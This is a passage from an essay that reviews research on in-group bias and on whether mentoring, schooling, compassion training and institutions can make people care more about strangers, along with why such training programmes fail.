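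Altruism and parochialism both put people at a disadvantage within their own group. An altruist gives up 0.01 units of payoff to produce 0.02, which the group's 26 adults of the same generation share equally, so the altruist gets back less than 0.001. When two groups meet peacefully, each tolerant person gains 0.001 from every tolerant person in the other group, up to 0.026 in total, and parochial people gain nothing. If groups never fought, selection would remove both traits.

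War can reverse this. If parochial altruists make up 60% of one group and 40% of another, and the groups' meeting turns hostile, they go to war with a probability of 20%, the gap between those shares. War kills 14% of the fighters on both sides. If the stronger side wins, half of the surviving losers also die, and the winners' children take over the losers' territory. Groups with many fighters therefore replace groups with few, even though fighters do worse than others in their own group.

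In the simulations, the population spent most of its time in one of two states. In the peaceful state, about 4% of people were parochial altruists and 24% of meetings between groups were hostile. In the warlike state, about two-thirds of people were parochial altruists and about three-quarters of meetings were hostile. Neither altruism nor parochialism could have spread alone. People who were both generous and tolerant, the type closest to what Godwin wanted, never became common in either state.

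This would be discouraging if the model described real human genes, but Choi and Bowles write that there is no evidence that the two genes exist, and that teaching can readily redirect parochialism and even override it. Researchers also disagree about how important conflict between groups was in the evolution of human cooperation. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees*, a 2022 review, describes competing theories that stress shared child care or the need to find food together.

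*Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* (Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues, 2025) reports that most scholars now find the genetic version of the model implausible, because it depends on doubtful assumptions about prehistoric life. The study also tested whether altruism and parochialism go together in living people. Participants divided money between themselves and a member of their own group. They then divided money between a member of their own group and a member of another, with nothing at stake for themselves. The groups included fans of rival German football clubs, and American Democrats and Republicans.

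In about half of the 2,156 measurements, people treated the two groups more or less alike. In the German and American samples, people who were more generous with their own money also tended to be more even-handed between groups, with correlations between 0.43 and 0.62. This fits poorly with the view that generosity and hostility go together, although the model doesn't strictly rule out such a correlation, since people in it inherit the two traits separately. Participants also gave up nothing by being even-handed.

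The Nyangatom of Ethiopia, who have deadly conflicts with neighbouring peoples, behaved differently. Of 111 participants, 100 favoured a fellow Nyangatom over a member of a hostile group. The comparison with German football fans shows that partiality varies a great deal between populations and the enemies they have in mind, which we wouldn't expect if it were a simple fixed trait. It can't show that conflict made the Nyangatom partial, because the two groups differ in many ways besides their exposure to violence.

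### Sweets for the other school

If partiality is a default, it should appear in young children. In *Egalitarianism in young children*, Fehr, Bernhard and Rockenbach (2008) had 229 Swiss children aged three to eight decide how to divide sweets with an anonymous partner. Each child made three choices. In the first, the child got one sweet either way and decided whether the partner got one or none. In the second, the child again got one and decided whether the partner got one or two. In the third, the child could keep two sweets or give one to the partner. About half of the children had a partner from their own playschool, kindergarten or school, and the rest had a partner from a different one. The experimenters used group photographs to show the children which group their partner came from.

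Only the third choice required children to give something up in order to share. With partners from their own school, 9% of children aged three and four shared, compared with 22% at five and six and 45% at seven and eight. With partners from another school, sharing did not rise with age, and only 12% shared at seven and eight. So the older children were more generous than the younger ones only toward their own group.

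Some favouritism appears early. The youngest children hardly shared with anyone when it meant giving up a sweet, but in the first game, where they lost nothing by giving, children of all ages were about 15 to 20 percentage points more likely to give to a partner from their own school. Selfishness seems to be the stronger default at three, with favouritism showing mainly when giving requires no sacrifice.

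These results are consistent with a trait that matures with age, but also with learning. Between the ages of three and eight, the children moved from playgroups into formal schools, where, as Fehr and colleagues point out, they probably learned that teachers approve of equal shares. They may have learned this as a rule about classmates. The photographs also showed children whom the participants knew and would see again the next day, so some of the favouritism may have been affection for friends rather than a preference for the group.

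The second game separates fairness from benevolence. The child got one sweet either way, so a child who cared about everyone's good should have let the partner have two. Among seven- and eight-year-olds with partners from their own school, 80% chose one each. The proportion who gave the partner as much as possible in both games that required no sacrifice fell from 43% at three and four to 16% at seven and eight. *The effects of intergroup competition on prosocial behaviors in young children* describes a similar decline in another sample, where 48% of children aged about three let the partner have the extra sweet or its equivalent, compared with 33% of those aged about six. Children's dislike of unequal shares grew with age, and this can make them treat people alike without wanting them to have more.

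### Groups that mean nothing

Classmates have a shared history, so psychologists also study groups that have none. In the minimal group experiment, which Henri Tajfel made famous in the early 1970s, the experimenter sorts people into two groups by a coin toss or some trivial preference. Members do not meet, and they have no past quarrel and nothing to gain. When they divide rewards between an anonymous member of their own group and one of the other, they still tend to favour their own. According to *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression*, researchers have repeated the result in several cultures and with young children.

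The best evidence that in-group bias is a default is that participants in experiments favor a group that did not exist ten minutes earlier, which nobody has had time to teach them to prefer. They may still have brought a learned habit with them. A child who has played in teams knows she is supposed to help her own side, and may apply that to any side an adult puts her on.

The same experiments suggest that people's loyalties are not limited to some particular group, such as their clan or nation. If a coin toss can create a loyalty, the boundary of the group is easy to move. This is both useful and dangerous for an organiser who wants impartial people. Makarenko's detachments, with their points and rivalries, gave children far stronger reasons to take sides than a coin toss does. A school could avoid adding to the problem by not dividing its pupils into competing teams, though that alone would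 not make them care about people they never see.

### Do infants prefer helpers?

Some psychologists have looked for moral preferences in infants, who are too young to have been taught much. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin and colleagues showed infants a character struggling to climb a hill, a second character who helped it up, and a third who pushed it down. They reported that the infants preferred the helper. The infants had no tie to any of the characters, so their preference looked like an inborn approval of kindness to others, which an upbringing in impartial concern might have built on.

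The result did not hold up in a much larger test by ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that repeat infant experiments together. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* tested 1,018 infants aged five and a half to ten and a half months in 37 laboratories on five continents, and used the data from 567 of the infants. About 49% preferred the helper, close to the 50% expected by chance. The researchers concluded that the preference is weaker than earlier work suggested, develops later, or does not exist.

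Slightly older infants may prefer helpers. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (2026) found that infants looked longer at a helper than at a hinderer. But that experiment used a scene with a ball instead of a hill, and measured where infants looked rather than which character they reached for, so either change could explain the different result. Looking longer at a character is also weak evidence of approving of it.

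The failed replication removes one piece of evidence that people are born with the beginnings of impartial concern. It is not evidence that they are born partial, because the infants were not choosing between their own group and another.

### A person or a hundred dogs

Partiality towards one's own species seems to grow stronger after childhood. *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do* (Wilks, Caviola and colleagues, 2021) asked 207 American children aged five to nine and 222 adults to imagine two sinking boats, of which they could save only one. When one boat held a person and the other a dog, 35% of the children saved the person, 28% saved the dog, and the rest could not decide. Among adults, 85% saved the person and 8% the dog. When the choice was between one person and a hundred dogs, 71% of the children saved the dogs, while 61% of the adults saved the person.

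Children were less willing to save pigs than dogs, but still more willing than adults. Children and adults had similar views about how intelligent the animals were and how much they could suffer, so those views do not explain the difference. The gap also appeared when each boat carried one passenger, so the children were not simply choosing the larger number. In a second study, the researchers asked what a man who always does the right thing would do, and found much the same pattern.

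Wilks and colleagues suggest that people learn the strong adult preference for humans, probably in adolescence, when they find out how farms and laboratories use animals. The children's answers did not change noticeably between ages five and nine, which is consistent with the preference developing later. But it could also develop at puberty regardless of what people are taught, and the study included nobody between nine and adulthood.

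*Children Value Animals More Than Adults Do* (Paruzel-Czachura et al., 2024) found a similar gap in Poland, using toy figures in a runaway-train scenario. 58% of children and 83% of adults prioritised one person over one dog. Polish children seem to favour humans more than American children do, which may reflect cultural learning, but the two studies used different methods.

These findings are the clearest sign that at least one kind of partiality starts out weaker than it later becomes. They don't show that children begin impartial and adults make them partial. American children who spent time with dogs were more inclined to save dogs, so some may have been favouring a familiar companion, which is another kind of partiality. Wilks and colleagues also expect that many children would save their mother before any number of animals. Concern doesn't simply shrink with age, either. In *The developmental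 origins of moral concern*, older children cared less than younger ones about cats, but more about sick children, people in wheelchairs and trees.

### What twins can and cannot tell

People who claim that upbringing makes little difference most often cite twin studies. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins resemble each other more in some trait than fraternal twins do, genes probably explain the extra resemblance. In the simplest calculation, researchers double the difference between the two correlations to estimate how much of the variation is genetic. If identical twins correlate at 0.50 and fraternal twins at 0.25, genes account for 50% of the variation. That fully explains the identical twins' correlation of 0.50, so growing up in the same home adds nothing. The other 50% comes from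 whatever differs between twins in one family, such as an illness, a friend or an error in the test. The method assumes that parents and others do not treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect the trait.

Real results for adults are close to this example. According to *Genetic and environmental contributions to prosocial behaviour*, several studies attribute about half of the variation in altruism, empathy and social responsibility to genes, and by adolescence most of the rest comes from experiences siblings do not share. Parents' income and general parenting style seem to do little to make siblings alike in kindness.

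The genetic share is smaller when researchers measure behaviour with money. *Oxytocin and Vasopressin Receptor Gene Polymorphisms* describes twin studies that used a trust game, in which a player decides how much money to hand to a partner who may return some of it. Genes accounted for about 10% of the variation in trust in the United States and 20% in Sweden, with wide margins of error. The amounts identical twins handed over correlated at only 0.13 and 0.25, respectively. But players may hand over money because they expect to get more back, so the game is an imperfect measure of concern for the partner.

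None of these traits is the same as impartiality. For example, Knafo-Noam, Uzefovsky and colleagues (2015), in *The prosocial personality and its facets*, asked the mothers of 183 pairs of seven-year-old twins in Israel to rate how much each child shared, helped and showed concern. A mother mostly sees her child with family and friends, so a boy who was kind to his sister and indifferent to everyone else might score very well.

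The more serious limit, which applies to twin studies of any trait, is that they measure why people differ under the conditions they grew up in, not how much everyone could change under other conditions. For example, people in some country who find 100 coins might give strangers 10 of them on average, with some giving 5 and others 15, and genes might explain half of the variation. If a new kind of school then led everyone to give 20 more coins, the average would triple, but people would differ from one another exactly as much as before. A twin study would therefore still attribute half of the variation to genes and none to the home.

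Heritability is the genetic share of the variation in a trait, so it can't show whether the trait is fixed or flexible. Genes are the reason people have two legs, but the heritability of leg number is low because most differences come from accidents. Similarly, if everybody inherited an equally strong preference for their own children, twin studies would not detect it, because there would be no variation to explain.

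The homes in twin studies differ in warmth, money and discipline, but hardly any of them can have tried to make a child care as much about a foreigner as about her own brother. If none did, the small effect of shared upbringing shows only that differences within the ordinary range of homes matter little. The kibbutzim suggest that upbringing outside that range can matter more. Growing up in a children's house made success at school depend less on the parents' education. This finding is about schooling, not kindness, but the community had changed how much a child's family mattered by changing where the child slept and who looked after it. Nobody ever did a twin study among Mohists or in Makarenko's colonies, and one might have given quite different figures from a study in Sweden.

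## Can upbringing or institutions widen concern for strangers?

Experiments can show, on a small scale, what an unusual upbringing would do, which twin studies can't. Since about 2010, several research groups have given some children or adults a new experience, then compared how they and similar people without it treated strangers. When participants are chosen by lottery, self-selection can't explain the difference, though it might on the kibbutzim.

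### An afternoon a week with a mentor

For *The Formation of Prosociality* (2018), Kosse, Deckers and colleagues recruited 590 children in Bonn and Cologne, mostly aged seven or eight, whose parents were poor, had little education or were raising them alone. A lottery selected 212 of the children to be offered a mentor from a charity called Balu und Du. The mentors, mostly university students, volunteered to spend one afternoon a week with a child for up to a year, cooking, visiting the zoo or just talking. They did not know what the researchers would measure. About a quarter of the selected children never got a mentor, mainly because there were too few mentors. On average, children and mentors spent about 92 hours together.

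The children then played three games with stars that they could exchange for toys. In one, they could either keep two stars or share them equally with an unknown child in their own city. In another, they divided six stars with a child in a nearby city. In the third, they divided six stars with a child in an African country who could not live with their parents. Charities delivered toys to real recipients in Germany and Togo. The researchers combined the children's gifts with their answers about trust and their mothers' ratings of their kindness.

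Just after the programme, children who had been offered a mentor scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the others. (About two-thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average.) Two years later they were still 0.22 ahead. Across all the children, scores rose by about 0.44 over those two years, so the initial lead was equivalent to about 15 months of growing up. If giving rose as much as the combined score, the offer of a mentor led the average child to give away about a quarter of a star more out of six.

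The researchers attribute about 40% of the effect to the company of an unusually kind adult, and another 20% to more time spent on activities such as conversation and games. These shares are less certain than the overall effect, because the lottery did not randomize how kind each mentor was.

Mentoring made these children as generous as children from better-off families in the same cities. This shows that generosity can still change at age eight, but not that it can be raised beyond the ordinary range. The researchers also averaged the three games, so the score doesn't show whether the children came to treat the child in Africa more like the child in their own city.

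### Rich and poor in the same classroom

In *Familiarity Does Not Breed Contempt*, Rao (2018) studied privileged children in Delhi. In 2007 the city's government made most elite private schools reserve a fifth of their places, free of charge, for children from poor families. The rule applied only to new admissions, so when Rao collected data on 2,362 pupils in 17 schools between 2012 and 2014, pupils in the younger grades at most of the schools had poor classmates and those in the older grades did not. A few schools were exempt, which allowed Rao to account for differences that come with age.

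Having poor classmates raised the share of rich pupils who gave up two weekend afternoons to make greeting cards for a children's charity from 24% to 37%. In another test, rich pupils divided ten rupees with an anonymous child at another school. Those without poor classmates gave about 27% to a poor child and 21% to a rich one. Having poor classmates raised gifts to poor children by 12 percentage points and gifts to rich children by 5. Since they also gave more to rich children, the pupils had become more generous in general and were not just sorry for the poor.

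Part of the effect came from working together. Ten of the schools assigned pupils to study groups by alphabetical order of first name, so chance largely determined whether a rich pupil worked with a poor one. Having a poor study partner raised rich pupils' gifts to poor strangers by about 11 points and their gifts to rich strangers by about 9.

Rao also measured prejudice with a relay race. Pupils watched two children sprint and chose one as a partner, knowing they would have to spend two hours with that child afterwards. At a school without poor pupils, 35% of choices favoured a slower rich runner over a faster poor one when the prize was 50 rupees, but only 5% did when it was 500. Having poor classmates reduced such choices by 12 percentage points on average, though this experiment compared only two schools.

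Other choices suggest that the pupils' fairness had grown more than their benevolence. In one game, they could give two schoolmates four rupees each, or give one eight and the other three. Having poor classmates made pupils 12 percentage points more likely to choose four each. That choice leaves one child with four rupees less so that the other can have one rupee more. Older Swiss children similarly refused to let a classmate have a second sweet.

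Rich pupils with poor classmates also did slightly worse in English and swore more. Rao studied them while they still shared a classroom with poor children, so nobody knows whether they will be more generous as adults.

### Lessons in understanding other people

Contact alone is not always enough. In south-eastern Turkey, local children and Syrian refugees had been at school together for about two years, but violence between pupils was still a serious problem. In *Building Social Cohesion in Ethnically Mixed Schools*, Alan, Baysan and colleagues randomly chose 40 of 80 primary schools to teach children to see things from other people's points of view. For three hours a week, from November 2018 to May 2019, the pupils read stories, watched cartoons and guessed what their friends were thinking. The materials never mentioned ethnicity. The other schools spent the same hours on subjects such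 as hygiene and art.

Pupils who had taken the lessons were 7 percentage points more likely to donate to an anonymous child outside their school, and 10 points more likely if they knew the child was a refugee. Serious violence recorded in school logs was over 60% lower, although pupils did not report significantly less bullying. The tests took place as the lessons ended, so they can't show whether the effects lasted.

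*The Right Timing Matters* (Breitkopf, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) studied 3,263 children in Bangladesh, about half of them at schools that taught 28 half-hour lessons on managing emotions and getting on with others. The lessons raised a combined score for kindness and generosity by 0.08 standard deviations, less than a third of the effect of the longer mentoring programme. They worked about equally well between the ages of 7 and 11, so there was no sign that children become harder to influence by the end of primary school. The researchers tested the children again 15 and 32 months later, but did not analyse those results because the pandemic had closed the schools for 20 months.

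Longer follow-ups of such programmes have mostly measured success at school. ECONtribute's *Mentoring improves educational outcomes for socially disadvantaged children* describes one for the German mentoring programme. *Empathy, Social Networks, and Academic Achievement*, by Cunha, Hu and colleagues, describes another for an app that Chinese parents used to teach empathy. The app had reduced bullying in the short run. The two years of evidence from Bonn and Cologne therefore remain the best sign that greater generosity can last.

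### Training adults in compassion

Adults can change too. *Distinct mental trainings differentially affect altruistically motivated, norm motivated, and self-reported prosocial* (Böckler, Tusche and colleagues, 2018) reports results from the ReSource project, which had 332 participants aged 20 to 55. Most practised meditation and related exercises for about half an hour a day, in three-month courses. One course trained attention to the present moment, one trained compassion and gratitude, and one trained perspective-taking. Ninety people had no training. Participants played games for money with strangers, donated to charities and chose whether to help another player.

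Only the compassion course made people behave more altruistically, with a gain of 0.30 standard deviations over the untrained group. This means a randomly chosen person from the compassion course would improve more than a randomly chosen untrained person about 58% of the time.

The perspective course had no detectable effect, even though perspective-taking seemed to work in Turkey. But the Turkish lessons also encouraged children to feel what the characters felt, so they may have trained some compassion. Godwin recommended imagining oneself in another person's place, but the ReSource results suggest that understanding another person's position may not be enough to make someone help.

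Participants rated themselves as kinder after all three courses, including the one on attention. But those whose self-ratings rose most were no more likely than others to have become more generous (the correlation was −0.02). Researchers using only questionnaires would have concluded that all three courses worked.

People who had spent three months practising compassion may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see, while the untrained group had no reason to. *The impact of mindfulness meditation on social and moral behavior* raises another possibility, that meditation makes people care less about money rather than more about others. This doesn't fit the ReSource results very well, because the attention course should then have increased giving as well. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which people who had practised compassion helped strangers more than people who had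 trained their memory.

There is little evidence of how long the effect lasts. One group finished the compassion course, spent three months on perspective-taking, and then took the tests again. Its altruism did not change significantly over the nine months as a whole.

### Cousins and the Church

*The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation* (Schulz, Bahrami-Rad and colleagues, 2019) argues that the Western Church, which became the Roman Catholic Church, changed how people in much of Europe treated strangers. European families were once organised much like families elsewhere (Harvard Gazette, *Roman Catholic Church ban in the Middle Ages loosened family ties*, 2019). During the Middle Ages, the Church began to ban marriage between cousins and other relatives.

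Suppose a farmer's clan has always married within itself. His uncles are also his in-laws, and they help him when a harvest fails, so he can cheat a travelling merchant with little risk to himself. Once the Church forbids cousins to marry, his children have to marry outside the clan. After several generations, his descendants have relatives scattered over many villages and no clan to rely on. They need help from neighbours and trade with strangers, so they benefit from being honest with both.

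Schulz and colleagues rated the strength of kin networks using customs such as cousin marriage, polygamy and living in extended families. They also counted the centuries each population had spent under the Church, and compared both with 24 psychological measures. People from places with weaker kin networks and longer exposure to the Church tended to be more individualistic, less conformist and more trusting of strangers. They found similar patterns across countries, across regions of Europe and among the children of immigrants.

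One measure is how people behave when rules are not enforced. For years, New York could not make foreign diplomats pay parking fines. According to *Mapping the end of incest and dawn of individualism* (2019), diplomats from countries with more cousin marriage got more tickets and paid fewer of them.

All this evidence is correlational. The Church's rules may have caught on most easily where kin ties were already loose. Countries that spent centuries under the Western Church also came to share trade, laws, schools and wealth, any of which could make people trust strangers. Neighbouring countries copy one another, so they are not fully independent evidence. Comparisons within Europe and among immigrants' children reduce these problems but do not remove them. Jonathan Beauchamp, one of the researchers, warned against assuming that looser kin ties are better, since close families support their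 members when money is short.

Even if the theory is right, the Church did not make Europeans impartially benevolent. Someone can trust strangers and pay fines without sacrificing anything for other people. Several countries with long exposure to the Church's rules also ran the Atlantic slave trade. A Lisbon merchant could deal honestly with a stranger from Antwerp and still sell Africans. Weaker clans may have led people to deal fairly with some outsiders while excluding others entirely. The rules also limited whom people could marry but did not limit how much they could favour their own children.

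### People who hid Jews from the Nazis

A few people have come much closer to the ideal than the participants in these trials did. In Nazi-occupied Europe, some non-Jews risked their lives to hide Jews or help them escape. *The Altruistic Personality* (Oliner and Oliner, 1988) compared rescuers with bystanders and found that rescuers had more empathy and a stronger sense of connection to others.

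According to Kirkus Reviews' summary of the Oliners' findings, rescuers tended to come from close families whose parents taught them that they must help other people. The parents were seldom arbitrary, and those who punished their children almost always explained why. Non-rescuers described colder and more authoritarian homes. Rescuers were also more likely to have grown up with friends of other religions and social classes.

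These influences resemble those that worked in Germany and Delhi, which were a kind adult and friendships with people from other backgrounds. They also give some support to Godwin's later hope that concern for strangers would grow out of family affection. Most rescuers seem to have had plenty of the family feeling that the *Catechism of a Revolutionary* had told people to stifle for a greater cause.

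Rare acts are difficult to explain after they have happened. The Oliners interviewed people decades later, and a woman who had hidden a family might remember her mother's lessons about kindness better than a woman who had not. Chance mattered too, because some people had a spare attic or a Jewish friend who asked for help. Yad Vashem's *The Rescuer Self* adds that rescuers offered help only if they thought it had a good chance of working. Some bystanders may have cared as much but seen no way to succeed. Researchers also could not interview rescuers whom the Nazis had caught and killed. Midlarsky (2005), who studied rescuers' personalities, accepts that such work is less rigorous than a laboratory experiment.

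Even a large difference in upbringing between rescuers and other people would predict very little about any one person. Suppose one person in a thousand became a rescuer, and 70% of rescuers but only 35% of other people grew up in warm families. People from warm families would then be about four times as likely as others to become rescuers, but only about two in a thousand of them would do so.

### Giving a kidney to a stranger

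People who donate a kidney to a stranger are easier to study, because they are alive and have usually acted recently. *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns* (Rhoads, Vekaria and colleagues, 2023) compared six groups of altruists, including kidney donors, heroic rescuers, bone marrow donors and aid workers, with other people. The altruists were more honest and humble, and less overwhelmed by other people's distress. They also showed less social discounting, the tendency to value people's welfare less the more socially distant they are.

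Social discounting is the tendency to be less generous to people who are socially more distant. To measure this, researchers may ask someone to imagine a list of 100 people, from the person closest to them (number 1) to a near stranger (number 100), and to say how much money they would give up for the person at a given place. The answers roughly fit the formula *V* / (1 + *kN*), where *N* is the place on the list, *V* is the amount the respondent would give up if distance made no difference, and *k* is how steeply generosity falls.

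For example, a woman with a *V* of 80 euros and a *k* of 0.05 would give up 76 euros for the first person and 13 for the hundredth. If her *k* were 0.01, the amounts would be 79 and 40. She would give up almost the same amount for her closest friend, but three times as much for a stranger. Someone with equal concern for everybody on the list would have a *k* of zero. The altruists' generosity fell less steeply than other people's, so they were closer to this ideal, but this does not show that they reached it.

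Donors' moral views support the same conclusion. *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists* (Amormino, Ploe and Marsh, 2022) compared 61 people who had given a kidney to a stranger with 58 who had not. The donors agreed more strongly that people should help others impartially, but were no more willing to harm some people for the benefit of others. They hold a large part of Godwin's view without any sign of the ferocity that Mackintosh feared it would produce in believers.

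As in the ReSource project, questionnaires can fail to detect altruism. *Is costly punishment altruistic?* reports that kidney donors did not rate their own empathy higher than other people rated theirs.

Biology may play some part. In 2014 Abigail Marsh and colleagues scanned the brains of 19 donors and found that the right amygdala, a region that helps people recognise fear, was larger on average than in a comparison group. It also responded more to frightened faces. With so few donors, the size of the difference is uncertain. The difference also need not be inborn, since Böckler and colleagues cite evidence that compassion training changes the structure of brain regions involved in social feeling. Donors also took these tests after donating, and the experience may have changed how they think about strangers. There is much less evidence about how donors grew up.

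### A brother or a stranger?

The trials show that some kinds of upbringing can change how much people do for strangers. They provide much less evidence about partiality, because most of the games had people choose between a stranger and themselves, or between two strangers. Suppose a girl gives her own good a weight of 10, her brother's 8 and a stranger's 2. After a year with a mentor, the weights are 10, 9 and 3. She now gives more to strangers, but she favours her brother over them by the same amount as before. To measure that favouritism, researchers would have to let children divide toys between a sibling and a child in Togo.

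Even when choosing between themselves and a stranger, the children fell well short of equal concern. Rich pupils in Delhi with poor classmates gave a poor child an average of 3.6 of their ten rupees. A pupil who cared equally about himself and the poor child would probably have given more than half, since a rupee is worth more to the poor child. None of these programmes produced a group of people who cared equally about everyone, and the individuals who came closest seem to have become that way without anyone planning it.

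The small effects could mean that concern for strangers is hard to increase, or that nobody has tried very hard. The children in Bonn and Cologne spent 92 hours with their mentors, less than 2% of their waking hours in a year. They spent most of the rest at home and at school, where nobody had changed anything.

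## Which faults in the training could explain the failures?

Unlike the German mentors, Soviet schools and kibbutz children's houses worked with children for years, so if they did little to make children care about outsiders, lack of time was not the reason. According to the training-process explanation, they spent that time teaching or rewarding something else. Experiments have found several ways this can happen, though mostly with small samples and low stakes, and no single way fits all four movements equally well.

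### Paying children to help

Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds*, tested how rewarding toddlers for helping affects them. A woman at a desk dropped a pen or a paper ball and couldn't reach it, and the child could pick it up for her. She gave some children who helped a toy cube that they could use to set off a jingling machine. She thanked and praised others, and took the object from the rest without a word. After a child had helped five times, the experimenters stopped giving cubes and praise. They also put a musical toy in the opposite corner, so the child now had to leave a game to help.

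In this second phase, the children the woman had ignored helped in 89% of trials, those she had praised in 81%, and those she had given material rewards in 53%. The usual explanation for why the rewarded children helped less is that they had come to see helping as a way to get rewards. But each group had only 12 children, and only two of the 36 stopped helping altogether, both from the rewarded group.

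Ulber, Hamann and Tomasello (2016), in *Extrinsic Rewards Diminish Costly Sharing in 3-Year-Olds*, tried something similar with 96 children at the same institute. A child and a puppet pulled a rope together to release four marbles, and three of them rolled to the child. Children who had received small gifts for handing one over did so less often when the gifts stopped. They also shared less in a new task with dice, for which they had never been rewarded. In the first experiment the puppet gave the gifts, so the children may have been punishing it for stopping. In the second, an adult gave the gifts, and rewarded children still shared less in the dice task, but the effect on sharing marbles was weaker and not quite statistically significant. Rewarded children also gave away about as many stickers as the others, though they needed more prompting.

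There is plenty of evidence that rewards can reduce people's interest in activities in general. *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) combined 128 studies. Rewarding people for taking part in an activity reduced how much they later chose to do it by 0.40 standard deviations, while praise increased it by 0.33.

Rewards can still increase helping while they last. In an experiment described in *Preschoolers' Helping Motivations*, more four- and five-year-olds helped after hearing that they would get something for it. An organiser who looked only at conduct during the programme would conclude that the rewards were working. The damage does not always appear after the rewards end, either. In *Las recompensas extrínsecas y las tendencias altruistas* (2024), which repeated the toddler experiment with four-year-olds, none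 of the rewarded children stopped helping.

The damage also depends on people already wanting to help, as Warneken and Tomasello's team and Ulber's team both point out. Most toddlers like handing a pen to a woman in the same room, but concern for people one will never meet may be so weak at the start that a reward has little to displace. So this fault better explains how a programme might spoil ordinary kindness than why it fails to create concern for foreigners.

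This explanation best fits Makarenko's points and the Mohists' plan to promote people who conformed. But Soviet schools and Mohist superiors also relied heavily on praise, which did the toddlers no harm. The kibbutzim paid everyone the same, and Godwin objected to rewards on principle, so their troubles must have had other causes.

### Flipping a coin in private

A programme can also teach people to look moral. *In a Very Different Voice* (Batson, Kobrynowicz and colleagues, 1997) describes experiments in which participants divided two tasks between themselves and a stranger, one dull and one that could earn a raffle ticket. Sixteen of 20 people gave themselves the raffle task, though only one person said afterwards that this was the moral choice. In another version, the experimenters suggested flipping a coin and left each participant alone to decide. Ten of 20 flipped it, and nine of those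 ten ended up with the raffle task. If the coin were fair and everyone followed the result, nine or more of the ten would get that task only about 1% of the time.

*Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons* (Sie, 2015) reviews this experiment and several variations. On a nine-point scale, people who had used the coin rated the morality of their choice at 7.11 on average, compared with 3.56 for those who had not. Writing the outcome on each side of the coin, so that nobody could confuse heads and tails, made no difference. When participants heard that the stranger would learn how they had decided, 80% used the coin, but they kept the good task as often as before. The cheating stopped only when there was a mirror on the wall, which makes people more aware of themselves.

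In *Moral masquerades*, Batson (2008) concludes that people mostly want to appear moral, to themselves as well as to others, without making the sacrifices that being moral requires. He adds that imagining oneself in the other person's place has only a limited effect, which counts against Godwin's advice. Sie thinks this judgement of people is too harsh, because someone who happens to get first choice does not obviously owe a stranger an equal chance, and participants may have accepted that principle only because the experimenters had mentioned it. This is a good defence of the participants who simply took the better task, but a weaker one of those who flipped the coin, lost and took it anyway. Even so, they may have hoped to win honestly and made excuses only after they lost.

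Children learn to use the coin as they get older. Shaw, Montinari and colleagues (2012), in *Children Develop a Veil of Fairness*, let 566 Italian schoolchildren choose between taking the better of two prizes and flipping a coin for it behind a screen. About 37% of those aged six to eight flipped, compared with 53% of those aged nine to eleven. Of the children who flipped, 61% in the younger group and 63% in the older one reported winning. Older children were thus more willing to use a fair procedure but no more honest about the result. (Other researchers later accused one of the paper's authors, Francesca Gino, of using falsified data elsewhere. Her co-authors state on the website Many Co-Authors that she did not collect or analyse these data.)

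These figures are better than they look, because if half the children really won and 62% said they had, only about a quarter of the losers lied. The other three-quarters gave up the better prize even though nobody could have caught them lying.

*Toddlers Help Anonymously* (2016) cites evidence that toddlers, unlike preschoolers and adults, help whether or not anyone is there to encourage them. Children therefore seem to start thinking about their reputations somewhere between two and six. They may do so at any school, but a school that judges pupils in public gives them more reason to. Of the four movements, this explanation best fits the Soviet schools, where children's answers to moral dilemmas changed with the audience. The Mohists' chain of watchful superiors would probably have had the same effect. Public judgement doesn't explain the envelope game on the kibbutzim, in which members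 favoured their own kibbutz even though their choices were private.

### Saying what everyone else says

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for publicly expressing a preference one does not hold. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) tries to explain why revolutions surprise almost everybody, including the people who lead them. For example, the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure in September 1977, sixteen months before he fled. In Kuran's model, people decide what to say by weighing the benefit of siding with a camp, which grows with the camp's size, against the discomfort of lying. They ignore the effect on the country, since one voice hardly changes anything.

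In a hypothetical school, all six teachers privately think that its lessons in comradeship have failed. Each teacher gains one point of goodwill for every colleague who publicly expresses the same opinion as her. Lying loses two of the teachers four points each, a third teacher two points, and the other three one point each. At first everyone praises the lessons. Even a teacher who loses four points by lying keeps praising them, because speaking out would save her those four points but lose her five points of goodwill.

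Then one of these two bolder teachers, who is about to retire, stops caring about goodwill and says what she thinks. The other now has one ally, and honesty plus that ally's goodwill gives him five points, against four for staying in line, so he speaks too. With two allies, the third teacher gets four points for honesty and three for silence. Once three have spoken, the rest follow, and the whole staff has turned against the lessons in an afternoon. But if the third teacher had lost one point by lying instead of two, she would have stayed silent, and so would the remaining three. The teachers' opinions of the lessons are the same in both cases, and in either case an inspector would have heard only praise before the first teacher spoke.

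Preference falsification hides failure from the trainers. By punishing criticism, they make it risky for anyone to tell them that a method doesn't work, so they keep using it. It also hides the failure from everyone else. Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) argues that East Europeans who concealed their dislike of communism misled even themselves about how weak their governments were. The Czechoslovak government ran opinion polls, but in its bulletin of results it reminded pollsters not to show the results even to friends. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, quotes a former Nazi's question about life under Hitler: "How would anybody know what somebody else opposes or doesn't oppose?"

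Preference falsification explains why a failure can last for decades, but not why the training failed. The theory is also about political support rather than benevolence. A Soviet nurse could have despised the party, praised it every May Day, and been devoted to her patients. The theory is hard to refute as well, because a historian who believes it can dismiss any expression of loyalty as insincere.

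This explanation fits the Soviet Union and its allies very well. It would probably have fitted a Mohist state too, despite the subjects' duty to admonish superiors who were wrong. Kibbutz members complained openly about communal sleeping from the 1950s, voted on it, and could leave, so the bad news did get through, though slowly. Godwin had no power to frighten anyone, but many of his readers seem to have praised him and then abandoned him when their friends did.

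### Partial trainers, narrow targets and missing checks

The people who run a programme have families, friends and countries of their own, and may favour them. If a headmaster teaches the brotherhood of man but finds his nephew a place at the school, his pupils will notice. The German mentoring trial suggests that children become more generous partly by spending time with a generous adult, and they can presumably pick up favouritism in the same way.

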